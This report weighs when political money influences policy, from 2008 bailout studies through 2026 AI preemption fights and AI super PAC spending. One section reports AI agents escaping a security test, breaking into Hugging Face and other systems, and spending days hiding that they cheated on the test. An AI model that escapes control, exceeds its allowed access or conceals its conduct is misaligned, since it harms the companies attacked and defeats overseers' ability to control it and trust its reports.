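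*The Political Economy of Discretionary Spending* (Boone, Dube and Kaplan, 2014) found little sign of political targeting in where the stimulus money went. The districts of party leaders got no more than those of ordinary members. This is compatible with evidence that connections affected which companies within an area got grants, if formulas and need largely determined how much each area received.

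### A grant is easier to win than a rule

All these companies wanted money for themselves from programmes that already existed. The Treasury was going to invest in hundreds of banks anyway, and approving one more drew little opposition. A bank also needed approval only from its regulator and the Treasury, not from both chambers of Congress.

Safety donors want rules that would bind some of the richest companies in the world, and those companies can fight back. Winning such a rule looks more like passing the rescue law itself. The House voted the rescue down on September 29, 2008, then passed a revised version four days later, so the outcome was uncertain and depended on a small number of members. Vukovic cites research by Mian and colleagues that found financial industry contributions strongly predicted which members voted for the law. Since companies tend to give to politicians who already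 agree with them, this doesn't prove that the money won any votes.

The studies also compare connected companies with unconnected ones only during a crisis. A donor deciding when to spend most needs to know whether money buys more in a crisis than in a normal year, and testing that requires comparing the same kind of spending on the same kind of decision in both.

A crisis law can also include provisions that have little to do with the crisis. In 2008, Congress put a solar tax credit into the bank rescue. The credit's supporters needed finished text and an ally who could get it into a bill that was going to pass, but they didn't need to persuade anybody that it would save the banks. This is the closest example from 2008 to what a safety donor might hope to do.

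### What they paid for in advance

Banks without political connections had little time to build them before applying for the 2008 rescue. The Treasury announced the Capital Purchase Program on October 14, 2008, and applications closed a month later, on November 14. In January 2009, the Treasury restricted lobbyists' contacts with officials about applications.

Much of the political spending in these studies therefore came before the programmes existed. Blau and colleagues counted five years of earlier lobbying. Duchin and Sosyura counted contributions from the 2007–2008 election cycle, and the contributions that mattered in the study by Choi and colleagues came before Congress enacted the stimulus. Adelino and Dinc come closest to showing that a company can buy help after it gets into trouble, because the companies they studied were responding to their own financial distress.

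The government had prepared too. In April 2008 two Treasury officials wrote a memo known as "Break the Glass", which set out options for rescuing the banks, including buying bad assets from the banks and investing directly in them. When the crisis came, the Treasury first planned to buy the assets and then switched to investing in the banks.

Old connections seem to lose value fast. Directors with government backgrounds helped if they were on the board during the crisis, but not if they had left before 2008. Duchin and Sosyura compare political connections to insurance against extreme events, and as with insurance, the holder has to keep paying. Suppose a team of policy experts with good relationships in Congress costs $1 million a year, and the chance of a useful crisis is 20% each year. On average, the donor pays $5 million for each crisis in which the team is ready. That could be a bargain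 for a major law, but it uses half of a $10 million fund.

A donor can still sensibly hold some money back to spend once a policy window opens. That money can pay for more lobbyists, advertising in the states of undecided senators, or experts to answer objections to a draft. This spending helps an existing team do more but is unlikely to replace one.

### Gun laws after mass shootings

A crisis doesn't always help the side whose case it seems to support. *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2020) covers more than 20,000 gun bills and over 3,000 enacted laws from American states over about 25 years. It compares gun legislation in states after a mass shooting with legislation in states that hadn't had one.

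A mass shooting increased the number of gun bills introduced in the state over the next year by 15%, and the effect was larger when the shooting received more news coverage. But the number of laws loosening gun restrictions roughly doubled where Republicans controlled the legislature, and shootings had no significant effect on the laws enacted where Democrats did.

This result is the opposite of what we would expect if shootings helped gun-control groups. The same shooting can convince some legislators that too many people carry guns and others that more of the victims should have been armed. The study didn't measure spending, so it can't show how much of the result came from the gun lobby's money and how much from the views of legislators or their voters.

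Better preparation might change the pattern. Poliquin told UCLA Anderson Review that gun-control supporters had become more organised, and that he expected them to have specific policies ready whenever the issue made news, which earlier versions of the movement had failed to do. Their opponents were organising too, and more than 400 cities and towns had passed resolutions against enforcing new gun restrictions.

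### Were the AI incidents of 2026 focusing events?

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped control during a security test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic also disclosed in July that its agents had broken out of tests and into other companies' systems (Rozen 2026, *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents*). Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, later told senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents and that roughly 700 took part in the break-in. They then spent days trying to hide that they had cheated on the test (Liu 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

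These incidents fit most of Birkland's definition. They were sudden, harmed identifiable companies, and suggested that worse could follow. But unlike an earthquake, they could have been kept secret, and the public learned of them only because the companies disclosed them. Senator Andy Kim worried that many others may never become public. If so, requiring companies to report incidents would inform regulators and also increase the number of future incidents that can open a policy window.

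Bills appeared within days. On July 23 two House members, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, unveiled the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the government shut down or restrict dangerous models (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026). It would also make companies report incidents, according to *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident sparks bipartisan bill* (TechSpot, 2026). Another bipartisan group of six House members proposed independent safety audits. Before OpenAI's disclosure, Senator Mark Warner had already called for government testing of the most powerful models, according to *OpenAI模型失控引白宫关注，国会议员提出AI紧急关停法案* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese account of Reuters' reporting. He then cited the incident as a reason for such testing, much as supporters of public transport had attached their old proposal to new problems.

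Attention kept growing for two months. In August, 51 House Democrats signed letters asking OpenAI and Anthropic for explanations and calling for hearings (Stanciuc, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). By September 11, senators from both parties were demanding information from OpenAI (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026). AI companies disclosed further incidents during September, some involving government websites. An Anthropic researcher also resigned with a public warning about AI, and Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Because these events overlapped, nobody can say how much of the attention came from the July incidents alone.

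By mid-September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills, and Bullis (2026) noted in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that some would help the industry grow. Some House Democrats wanted to delay the autumn recess until Congress passed safeguards, CBS News reported in *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate but saw no quick path to a law. Two days after the call to delay the recess, Everett and Gold (2026) concluded in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before the midterms had essentially gone.

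Congress had passed none of these bills by early December. In Kingdon's terms, there was a pressing problem and a set of proposals, but political conditions were unfavorable. President Trump opposed regulation, as Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) pointed out, and the White House responded to the incidents with voluntary measures. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills. At a Senate hearing on September 30, the Republican chairman, Josh Hawley, suggested making developers pay for the damage their systems cause, but members of both parties worried that strict rules would let China get ahead.

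This looks most like the last row of the table of invented odds, with many hurdles easier to clear than usual and one or two almost impossible. Nobody has measured what lobbying achieved in these months. But a donor who paid for more meetings with members who already supported safeguards probably gained little, because those members weren't the ones blocking the bills.

The incidents may have done more to protect state laws. Trahan and Obernolte's June draft would have preempted state AI laws for three years. By December 4 there were three serious bills on the most advanced AI, including a revised FRONTIER Act, and none would override stronger state laws (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). One would require government approval before a company could release an advanced model. Hashim and Irwin (2026) argue in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*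 that the incidents and the backlash had made it untenable to preempt state laws without an equivalent federal standard. The midterm campaign was under way at the same time, so the change can't be attributed to the incidents alone.

Any of these bills that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The drafts and relationships behind the bills will still be usable if someone keeps paying the people who maintain them.

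## Does money buy less when the public cares about an issue?

Many political scientists who study business lobbying expect companies to get the most from it when the public is paying little attention. If they are right, rising salience (how much attention people pay to an issue and how much it affects their votes) weakens the AI industry's lobbyists, and may weaken the safety donors' lobbyists too. The case for spending in a crisis assumes the opposite, that public attention makes political money more useful.

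### Quiet issues and loud ones

Suppose a congressional committee has to decide which AI companies a safety reporting rule will cover. Almost no voter will hear about the decision, so a legislator who gets it wrong loses no votes and has little reason to study it closely. A company's lobbyist has already studied it and can hand over a draft definition. If the committee were voting on petrol taxes instead, the legislator would know roughly what voters wanted and would expect a rival to bring up the vote at the next election. A lobbyist's help would still be useful, but it couldn't make up for losing the seat.

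In *The Semisovereign People* (1960), the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider compared politics to a street fight. The bystanders outnumber the fighters, so they decide the outcome if they join in. The losing side therefore has a reason to draw them in, while the winning side wants them to stay out. A group with little money can improve its chances by making a private dispute public.

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Pepper Culpepper studied the rules on hostile corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Few voters cared about these rules, and company managers mostly got the ones they wanted, whichever party governed. Culpepper argues that managers succeeded because politicians and journalists deferred to their expertise, and because they sat on the working groups that wrote many of the rules. Managers had a harder time with executive pay, which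 angered the public.

Mark Smith's *American Business and Political Power* (2000) used the positions of the US Chamber of Commerce from 1953 to 1996 to identify issues on which American business was united. These issues tended to be visible and partisan, and Congress mostly followed public opinion and election results on them. Business therefore tended to lose when the public opposed it, even though we might expect it to be strongest when united. A company seeking a narrow tax break has fewer allies but also attracts less public attention.

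In *With a Little Help from the People?* (2018), Anne Rasmussen, Lars Mäder and Stefanie Reher studied advocates of all kinds on specific policy issues in Europe. Advocates were more likely to get the policy they wanted when more of the public agreed with them. This is a correlation, and advocates may choose causes that are already popular. But it is a reason not to credit a campaign's budget for a win that public opinion might have produced anyway.

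### What attention does to an extra dollar

A simple model makes the effect on donors clearer. Let S be a legislator's inclination to support a safety rule, on a scale from 0 to 1. P is how strongly voters favour the rule, L is how strongly the balance of lobbying favours it, and w is the weight the legislator gives to voters:

S = w × P + (1 − w) × L.

Suppose P is 0.7 and L is 0.2, so voters like the rule and most of the lobbying is against it. If the public cares little about the issue and w is 0.1, a donation that raises L by 0.1 raises S by 0.09. If the public cares a lot and w is 0.8, the same donation raises S by only 0.02. The industry's lobbying loses value at the same rate.

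A donor could also spend the money on publicity, to get voters to follow the issue. Raising w by 0.1 raises S by 0.05, whatever the starting value of w. If lobbying and publicity cost the same, lobbying is the better choice when w is below 0.5, and publicity is better when w is above 0.5. Publicity would hurt the industry in either case, because it would give more weight to voters who disagree with the industry.

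These numbers are invented, and the model assumes that voters' views are fixed and that legislators know them. It also treats a rule as a single thing that voters support or oppose, when a real bill has hundreds of details that voters have no view on.

### When organised groups win anyway

Some organised groups win even on issues the whole country is following. In April 2013, four months after the Sandy Hook school shooting, about 90% of Americans supported background checks for all gun buyers. The Senate voted 54 to 46 for a bill to expand the checks, six votes short of the 60 it needed. The gun lobby only had to block a change, and many opponents of gun control voted on that issue alone, while most supporters of background checks cared more about other issues.

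Attention can also fade before officials settle the details. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010, when voters were still furious with the banks, but the act left hundreds of rules for regulators to write. One of them, the Volcker Rule, restricts banks from trading for their own profit. Krawiec (2013) examined regulators' records of their meetings with outsiders about the rule and found that roughly nine in ten were with financial companies, their trade groups or their lawyers.

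New York's RAISE Act, which the governor weakened before signing, had a similar history on a smaller scale. A donor who funds a public campaign but stops when the bill passes may lose much of what the campaign won.

### What Americans tell pollsters about AI

Americans supported AI rules well before the incidents of 2026. In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. By October 2026, 66% wanted more regulation of AI and 12% wanted less, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Support for more regulation had risen six points since December 2025, and 61% of Republicans shared it. Navigator is a progressive polling project, but other pollsters found similar support. A Harvard/Harris poll reported in MediaPost's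 *Poll* (2026) found that 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI.

People can tell a pollster they want more regulation without giving anything up for it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found in September that 71% said they preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails, but a voter with that preference can still vote for the other candidate because of grocery prices.

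Surveys that make people choose between issues put AI far lower. In July 2026 Pew asked voters to say in their own words which one issue they most wanted their congressional candidates to talk about. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) reports that 29% named the economy and no more than 3% named AI. In October, after the break-in at Hugging Face and two months of bad news about AI, only 3% told NBC that AI data centres were the most important issue facing the country, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026).

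In April, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) found that 93% of senior congressional staff expected inflation to be among voters' top three issues, while 6% expected AI or data centres to be. After the election, *The Receipts* (Xu, Tang and Smedley, 2026) reported that 60% of voters put inflation among the five issues that most affected their vote.

Other evidence suggests that AI mattered a good deal to voters. In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). The polling firm Blue Rose Research found that AI was a bigger election issue than guns, climate change or abortion (Gizmodo, *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds*).

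The 3% and the 56% are compatible, because a voter can have several major factors but only one top issue. The questions also mention AI and data centres together, so we can't tell how many voters were thinking about dangerous AI systems. Reason adds that many voters blame data centres for high electricity prices, so some of those who named the cost of living may have been angry partly about AI.

### How many votes depend on AI?

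Legislators worry about the votes an issue could shift. Suppose a district has 250,000 voters, and 3% of them, or 7,500 people, care about AI more than any other issue. If a third of those people switched candidates because of AI, the margin would change by 5,000 votes, or 2 percentage points. That is enough to decide a close race but not to change the result in a safe seat.

Voters can switch candidates over an issue only if they see a difference between the candidates on it. In Pew's July survey, 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy, by far the highest share for any of the 12 issues covered, compared with 25% on crime. Neither party had an established advantage on AI, so either could still have gained votes from it, but if opposing candidates took similar positions, their gains would cancel out.

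This may explain why, in November, Democrats who featured data centres in their adverts tended to do worse than those who didn't. *Reason* suggests that so many candidates had turned against data centres that the adverts no longer set anyone apart. The candidates who ran these adverts may also have faced harder races, or voters may have cared more about other issues. A donor who wants to know whether AI adverts win votes would need an experiment to distinguish between these explanations.

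### The data-centre votes of November 2026

Opposition to data centres was strong months before the midterms. In May, seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre being built in their area, and 48% were strongly opposed (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). In September, Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for data centres. He still lost in November to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had blamed him for the pace of construction and wanted a moratorium. Democrats with hard-line positions on data centres also won the governorships of Ohio and Georgia (PBS News, 2026, *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead*).

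On the same day, voters decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, 21 of them in Ohio. Stanciuc reported that opponents of data centres won 40. Most of the measures proposed bans, moratoriums or tighter zoning. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that several of the Ohio measures won more than 70% of the vote. In Piqua, Ohio, where Meta plans a $1 billion data centre, residents also removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed it.

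These 41 places aren't a random sample, since a measure is more likely to reach the ballot where opponents have already organised. But the result is consistent with national opinion. In NBC's exit poll, 76% of voters said they would oppose a data centre in their community, and most Republicans were opposed too, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026).

The votes show how much public concern can matter when little stands between voters and a decision. A local ballot measure needs only a single majority vote, and no committee chairman can refuse to schedule it or senator filibuster it. The same voters also wanted Congress to regulate AI, but it passed no law doing so in 2026.

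Industry money had little visible effect. Ruddock reports that Leading the Future's affiliate Build American AI spent heavily on adverts in Ohio, the state where data centres lost most often. Nobody can say how the votes would have gone without the adverts, but if opponents won 70% of the vote in a town, reversing the result would have required changing the minds of more than a quarter of those opponents. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that AI super PACs had already cut their spending on congressional races as public anger grew.

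### State AI laws and the 99 to 1 vote

The fight over preemption is the longest test of money against opposition in AI policy. In May 2025 the House passed an enormous budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Because it was part of that bill, the ban never needed a separate vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for the bill, said afterwards that she hadn't known about the ban and would have voted no. The industry had come close to winning a major change in the law with little public attention, which is the situation Culpepper describes.

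The ban's opponents then drew in more people, as Schattschneider would have advised. Forty state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress against the ban, and 17 Republican governors did the same in June. Child-safety groups and musicians, who feared losing state laws that protected them, also objected. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee agreed to a five-year version with Ted Cruz, the ban's main supporter in the Senate, but then backed out. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

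The margin overstates the defeat. A day before the vote, the outcome depended on a few Republicans. Once the ban was certain to lose, its supporters had nothing to gain by voting to keep it, and Cruz himself voted to remove it.

Campaign money can't explain much of this vote. Leading the Future didn't launch until August 2025, and Public First followed months later. AI companies were already lobbying on a large scale, and several wanted a single federal standard, so the side with more money probably lost. Public concern can't fully explain the vote either, because there is little sign that many voters were following the issue in the summer of 2025. Governors and attorneys general also opposed the ban. They knew the state laws well and had easy access to senators from their own party. They could match the industry's expertise, which is usually its main advantage on issues that get little public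 attention.

The defeat may have led to more spending. The industry's investors set up Leading the Future the month after the vote, and NOTUS reported that the super PAC and its affiliates raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. Groups often spend more after they lose, so a researcher comparing each year's spending with its results would have to allow for this.

### A second defeat and an executive order

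Late in 2025, House Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes, but they gave up in early December. According to NOTUS, bipartisan opposition had defeated both attempts that year.

By then the industry had plenty of money. Leading the Future and its affiliates ended the year with $70 million in cash, more than half of what they had raised. But they were saving it for the midterms, so we can't tell from the second defeat what the money could have achieved in this fight, only that the prospect of it wasn't enough to change the result.

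President Trump then acted without Congress. On December 11, 2025, he signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considered too burdensome. But an executive order can't repeal a state law. Six months later, states were increasingly regulating AI, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

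### The rising price of preemption

Supporters of preemption offered more and more in return for it over 2026. The 2025 ban included no federal safeguards. Trahan and Obernolte's June 2026 draft, the Great American AI Act, paired a three-year freeze on state laws with twice-yearly audits of the leading AI companies. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

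In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would override state AI laws but let the government block unsafe models and give AI companies a legal duty of care (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By early December, the leading bills would have left stronger state laws in place. Congress hadn't passed any form of preemption, and Democrats had won a large majority for the Congress that meets in January 2027. Trump can still veto its bills, so a strong federal standard would need his agreement or a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

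Well-funded campaigns to change the law normally fail for a year and a half even without an angry public, so the industry's failure to win preemption doesn't show that the public beat its money. Preemption requires a new law, and most attempts to change the law fail. In the 98-issue study, even challengers with strong resources usually failed to get what they wanted within two years.

The change in the terms is better evidence that opposition mattered, because we would expect legislators to demand more from AI companies if they became more afraid of looking soft on them. The July incidents, rising anger about data centres and safety donors' lobbying could all have contributed, and nobody has separated their effects. Safety donors' money probably mattered least in July 2025, when there was little of it, and could have mattered most in 2026, when legislators were negotiating the text of a federal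 standard.

### Power bills and safety rules

The voters who oppose data centres and the donors who fear dangerous AI systems are allies only on some questions. Voters' main worry about data centres is electricity prices, according to Reason. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) also mentions local control. In September 2026, 27% of American workers feared that technology would make their job obsolete, up seven points in a year, according to *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026).

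A legislator can respond to these worries by making data centres pay for their own power or by funding retraining for workers. Neither would make a company test its models for dangerous abilities or report an AI agent that broke out of a test. A legislator who has voted for cheaper electricity can tell voters that he stood up to the AI companies, and may feel less pressure to support a safety rule.

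Restrictions on data centres could still help donors who want AI progress to slow down. Stanciuc cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the states likely to restrict data centres have about 45% of the country's planned capacity. But companies can build in other states or abroad, and a delay does little good unless someone uses the time to make AI safer.

Both preemption proposals spared state laws that many voters would miss, but left the laws that safety donors care about most open to negotiation. Trump's order asked advisers to draft a federal law overriding state AI laws, but told them to exempt state laws on child safety and most state rules on data centres. It did not exempt state laws on catastrophic risks. The July version of the FRONTIER Act preempted state law only on catastrophic risks.

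Rules on catastrophic risk may therefore get fairly little public attention even while AI as a whole gets a lot. Voters may notice if Congress does nothing about AI, but few will check which companies a reporting rule covers or who inspects their tests. Lobbying probably matters most on these details, and the industry can afford to lobby on all of them. A safety donor can respond by paying for experts who keep working after the bill passes, when regulators start to write the rules.

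## What did the rival AI super PACs achieve in 2026?

Besides lobbying policymakers, both camps tried to influence who was elected. White (2026), in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, counted $79 million in AI super PAC spending on 68 House and Senate seats. Most of the candidates these groups backed won their primaries, but many were already favourites. Democrats won almost all the close races in November, whichever candidate the AI groups backed, so there is little sign that their spending changed who sits in Congress.

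### The networks and their money

Leading the Future, the industry's main network, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in announced funding. It spends through Think Big, which backs Democrats, and American Mission, which backs Republicans. By October 2026 it had added a third arm, Building the Future, to support data centres. According to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million.

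Reported totals for the network vary widely. In June 2026, an NPR report carried by WYSU (2026) said it had raised more than $75 million. Two months later, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) described it as a $140 million network. The larger figure may include pledges, or money that affiliates hold and don't report to the Federal Election Commission.

Brad Carson and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, announced Public First in November 2025. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, raises most of the money. The group also has three super PACs. Jobs and Democracy PAC supports Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC supports Republicans, and Public First PAC supports both. As of April 2026, the nonprofit had disclosed only one donor, Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The nonprofit gave Jobs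 and Democracy PAC nearly $10 million between April and June, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*.

Meta concentrated on the states, where most AI laws have passed. It funded its own super PACs for state candidates and created another, California Leads, with Google.

Two smaller groups joined the safety side. Guardrails Alliance, which Democratic operatives formed in June to oppose Leading the Future, received money from current and former OpenAI employees and from John O'Farrell, a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz. Tomorrow Together appeared in October and attacked Republicans over AI in tight races.

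| Group | Promised or planned | Received | Spent on elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | More than $100 million (August 2025) | More than $75 million (June 2026, WYSU) | $28.4 million (mid-October 2026, Hashim and Irwin) |
| Public First | $15 million for a dozen Republicans in Congress (July 2026, Jenkins) | More than $80 million (June 2026, Axios) | Roughly $22 million or more, on primaries (October 2026, estimated from Sledge) |
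| Meta's committees | $65 million for state candidates, and $10 million for California Leads, shared with Google (August 2026, Jenkins) | — | Much of the $20 million in AI money for state races, most of it from Meta and Google (August 2026, Jenkins) |
| Guardrails Alliance | — | $1.65 million in new donations (October 2026, Hashim and Irwin) | $1.2 million (October 2026, Hashim and Irwin) |
| Tomorrow Together | $4 million (October 2026, Hashim and Irwin) | — | — |

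Public First spent at least about $22 million on primaries. Sledge found that the two main networks, Public First and Leading the Future, together spent $50.7 million on primaries, and Leading the Future had spent only $28.4 million in total by mid-October.

The safety side outspent the industry on federal elections. By November 6, Gage counted $44.4 million from pro-safety committees and $27.9 million from pro-industry ones. The total of $72.3 million is less than White's, probably because the two counts include different committees. The comparison leaves out Meta's spending in the states, issue adverts, and lobbying, on which the largest technology companies spend far more than safety groups do.

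Some of the largest spending figures in news coverage were only planned amounts. A Fox News headline reported that a new pro-AI group backed by Trump's allies intended to spend $100 million on the midterms. All the AI super PACs together spent $79 million on federal races, so no single group can have spent close to $100 million on them through a super PAC.

### The crypto industry's method

Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto’s Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026) reports that Leading the Future's donors were copying Fairshake, a super PAC network funded by cryptocurrency companies. Fairshake gives fairly small sums to many candidates of both parties who are very likely to win, which rewards allies and gives the network a high win rate. It also spends very large sums against a few critics to warn everyone else.

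The method seemed to work in 2024. Crypto groups spent $40 million on the Senate race in Ohio, where Sherrod Brown, a Democrat and prominent critic of the industry, lost his seat. Fairshake took credit for the defeat. Brian Armstrong of the crypto exchange Coinbase, one of its backers, said that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career".

If the warning works, it can be worth more than the seat. Defeating one critic removes one vote for regulation. If the defeat also makes 100 other members of Congress 3 percentage points less likely to vote for a rule, the rule loses another 3 votes on average, at no extra cost. But the warning works only if members believe that the money defeated the critic and could defeat them too.

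### How Fairshake did in 2026

After the November elections, a Fairshake spokesman told a newsletter that the network had backed the winner in 86 of its 93 races, or 92%. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, used a slightly different count and found that the network's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites and 10 of the 18 that were competitive. About half of the $154.5 million the network spent went to backing losing candidates.

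If Fairshake's money had no effect, the favourites always won, and each competitive race was a coin toss, the network would have won 83 of the 92 races on average, or 90%. It actually won 84. The money may still have helped. Raising the odds in every competitive race from 50% to 60% would have increased the expected number of wins to only about 85, a difference too small to distinguish from luck.

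A win rate also gives a safe incumbent's race, where the group made only a small gift, the same weight as the Senate race in Ohio. Brown ran there again in 2026, this time against the Republican Jon Husted. Crypto groups spent more than $40 million supporting Husted and $24 million opposing Brown, according to *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón, 2026). Brown won, although the industry spent 60% more trying to defeat him than it had in 2024, when he lost. His opponent and the national mood were different this time, so the comparison doesn't prove that the money was useless, but it makes Fairshake's claim to have beaten him in 2024 harder to believe.

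The network lost three of its four competitive general election races. Its one win was in Nebraska, where it spent $13.5 million against Dan Osborn, an independent challenging a Republican senator.

Crypto groups did better in primaries. They spent $48.5 million on competitive primaries and runoffs, and $30.8 million of it backed winners. Adverts may matter more in primaries because voters can't choose by party label, or the groups may have picked stronger candidates. The groups also had expensive failures, including about $10 million spent against Juliana Stratton in the Illinois Democratic Senate primary, which she won by nearly 8 points.

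White argues that members of Congress now have much less reason to fear Fairshake. Even before the election, that fear wasn't enough to pass the industry's main bill, the Clarity Act, which the Senate blocked in September.

### The New York primary

Alex Bores was to the AI industry roughly what Sherrod Brown was to crypto. He sponsored New York's RAISE Act and was running for Congress in the state's 12th District, in Manhattan. The district is safely Democratic, so the Democratic primary on June 23, 2026 effectively decided the seat.

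Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores. According to Jenkins, three other AI groups spent nearly $19 million supporting him, including $13 million from Jobs and Democracy PAC and $285,000 from Guardrails Alliance. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) puts the Public First network's share at about $15 million.

Bores's side and his opponents seem to have had similar amounts of money. AI groups spent $19 million for Bores, more than twice Leading the Future's $8 million on the other side. But Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, contributed $10 million in support of another candidate, Micah Lasher, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*. That brings the total for Bores's opponents to about $18 million. These totals exclude what the candidates' own campaigns spent.

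Lasher won with 39% of the vote, and Bores came a close second. Rogelberg reports that Lasher had been the favourite. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, and in his victory speech he told the two AI companies that he wouldn't be "taking my cues from either of you". He later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, according to Hashim and Irwin.

Leading the Future's $8 million did very little to secure a friendlier vote in Congress, because the winner also wanted to regulate AI. But it did keep out a legislator who had already passed an AI safety law and might have made the subject his main work. A committed sponsor of legislation can be worth much more to a cause than one more reliable vote, so Public First lost more than you would guess from how similar the two candidates were.

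Nobody knows whether the money changed the result. Bores might have won if Leading the Future had stayed out, or lost by much more without the $19 million. He told Jenkins that the race had brought a minor political issue to the forefront. A losing candidate has a reason to emphasise this, but the spending did make the primary national news.

Both sides also wanted to influence other politicians. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that Leading the Future wanted legislators to know it would target them if they pushed for AI rules without the industry's input. Public First wanted them to know they could count on its support. The attacks were not much of a deterrent, because a legislator who followed the race could reasonably conclude that a safety bill attracts $8 million in attacks and $19 million in help.

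Politicians were not obviously deterred from acting on AI afterwards. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) described candidates who favoured AI safety rules as "far from silenced", and members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September. But some members may have decided against writing a bill, which no public record would show. The July break-in at Hugging Face also gave legislators a new reason to act just when any deterrent effect should have appeared.

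### Near-perfect records on both sides

Leading the Future claimed early success. In March its candidates won or did well in several primaries in Texas and North Carolina. The network spent $500,000 supporting one of them, Jessica Steinmann in Texas, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). President Trump had also endorsed Steinmann, and his endorsement may well have mattered more to Republican voters.

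By July, 25 of the 28 candidates that Leading the Future supported had won their primaries, one had lost, and two had not yet had theirs, CNBC reported. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races and lost only Bores's. Both groups could have such strong records because they rarely oppose each other. Rogelberg reported in late June that New York's 12th was the only race so far in which they had fought each other. In Florida, both supported the same Republican candidate for governor, Byron Donalds.

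A count also gives larger wins and losses the same weight as smaller ones. White's *Election results* examined crypto and AI groups' primary spending in 88 seats that were on the ballot in November. The groups achieved their goal in 80 of them, or 91%, but only 72% of the money was on the winning side.

Even when spending did win a race, the result may be weak evidence of voters' views on AI. The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group critical of the big technology companies, collected more than 175 adverts from AI super PACs. Jenkins reported that most of them didn't discuss AI as an issue.

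### Safe seats and South Carolina

After New York, the two main networks largely avoided close contests. By late October, only 5% of the money they had spent directly on candidates had gone to contested general election races, according to Sledge. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

Observers Sledge interviewed thought the networks had realised how unpopular AI was. That is plausible, but Fairshake also makes most of its gifts to likely winners, as it did in 2024, when it wasn't in retreat. Leading the Future may have followed the same plan with less money than it expected, since it reported no new donations between July and September.

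Leading the Future's safe-seat spending included a surprising $200,000 in support of Nathaniel Moran, one of the two sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act. It may have hoped Moran would listen to it when his bill came up, or it may just have wanted another win.

The main exception was South Carolina's Senate race. Two of Leading the Future's super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican, Darline Graham, according to Stan (other counts are slightly lower). Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reported that her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, ran adverts about "Data Center Darline" that portrayed Graham as more interested in the president's data centre than in the cost of living. Andrews won a seat that Republicans had expected to hold.

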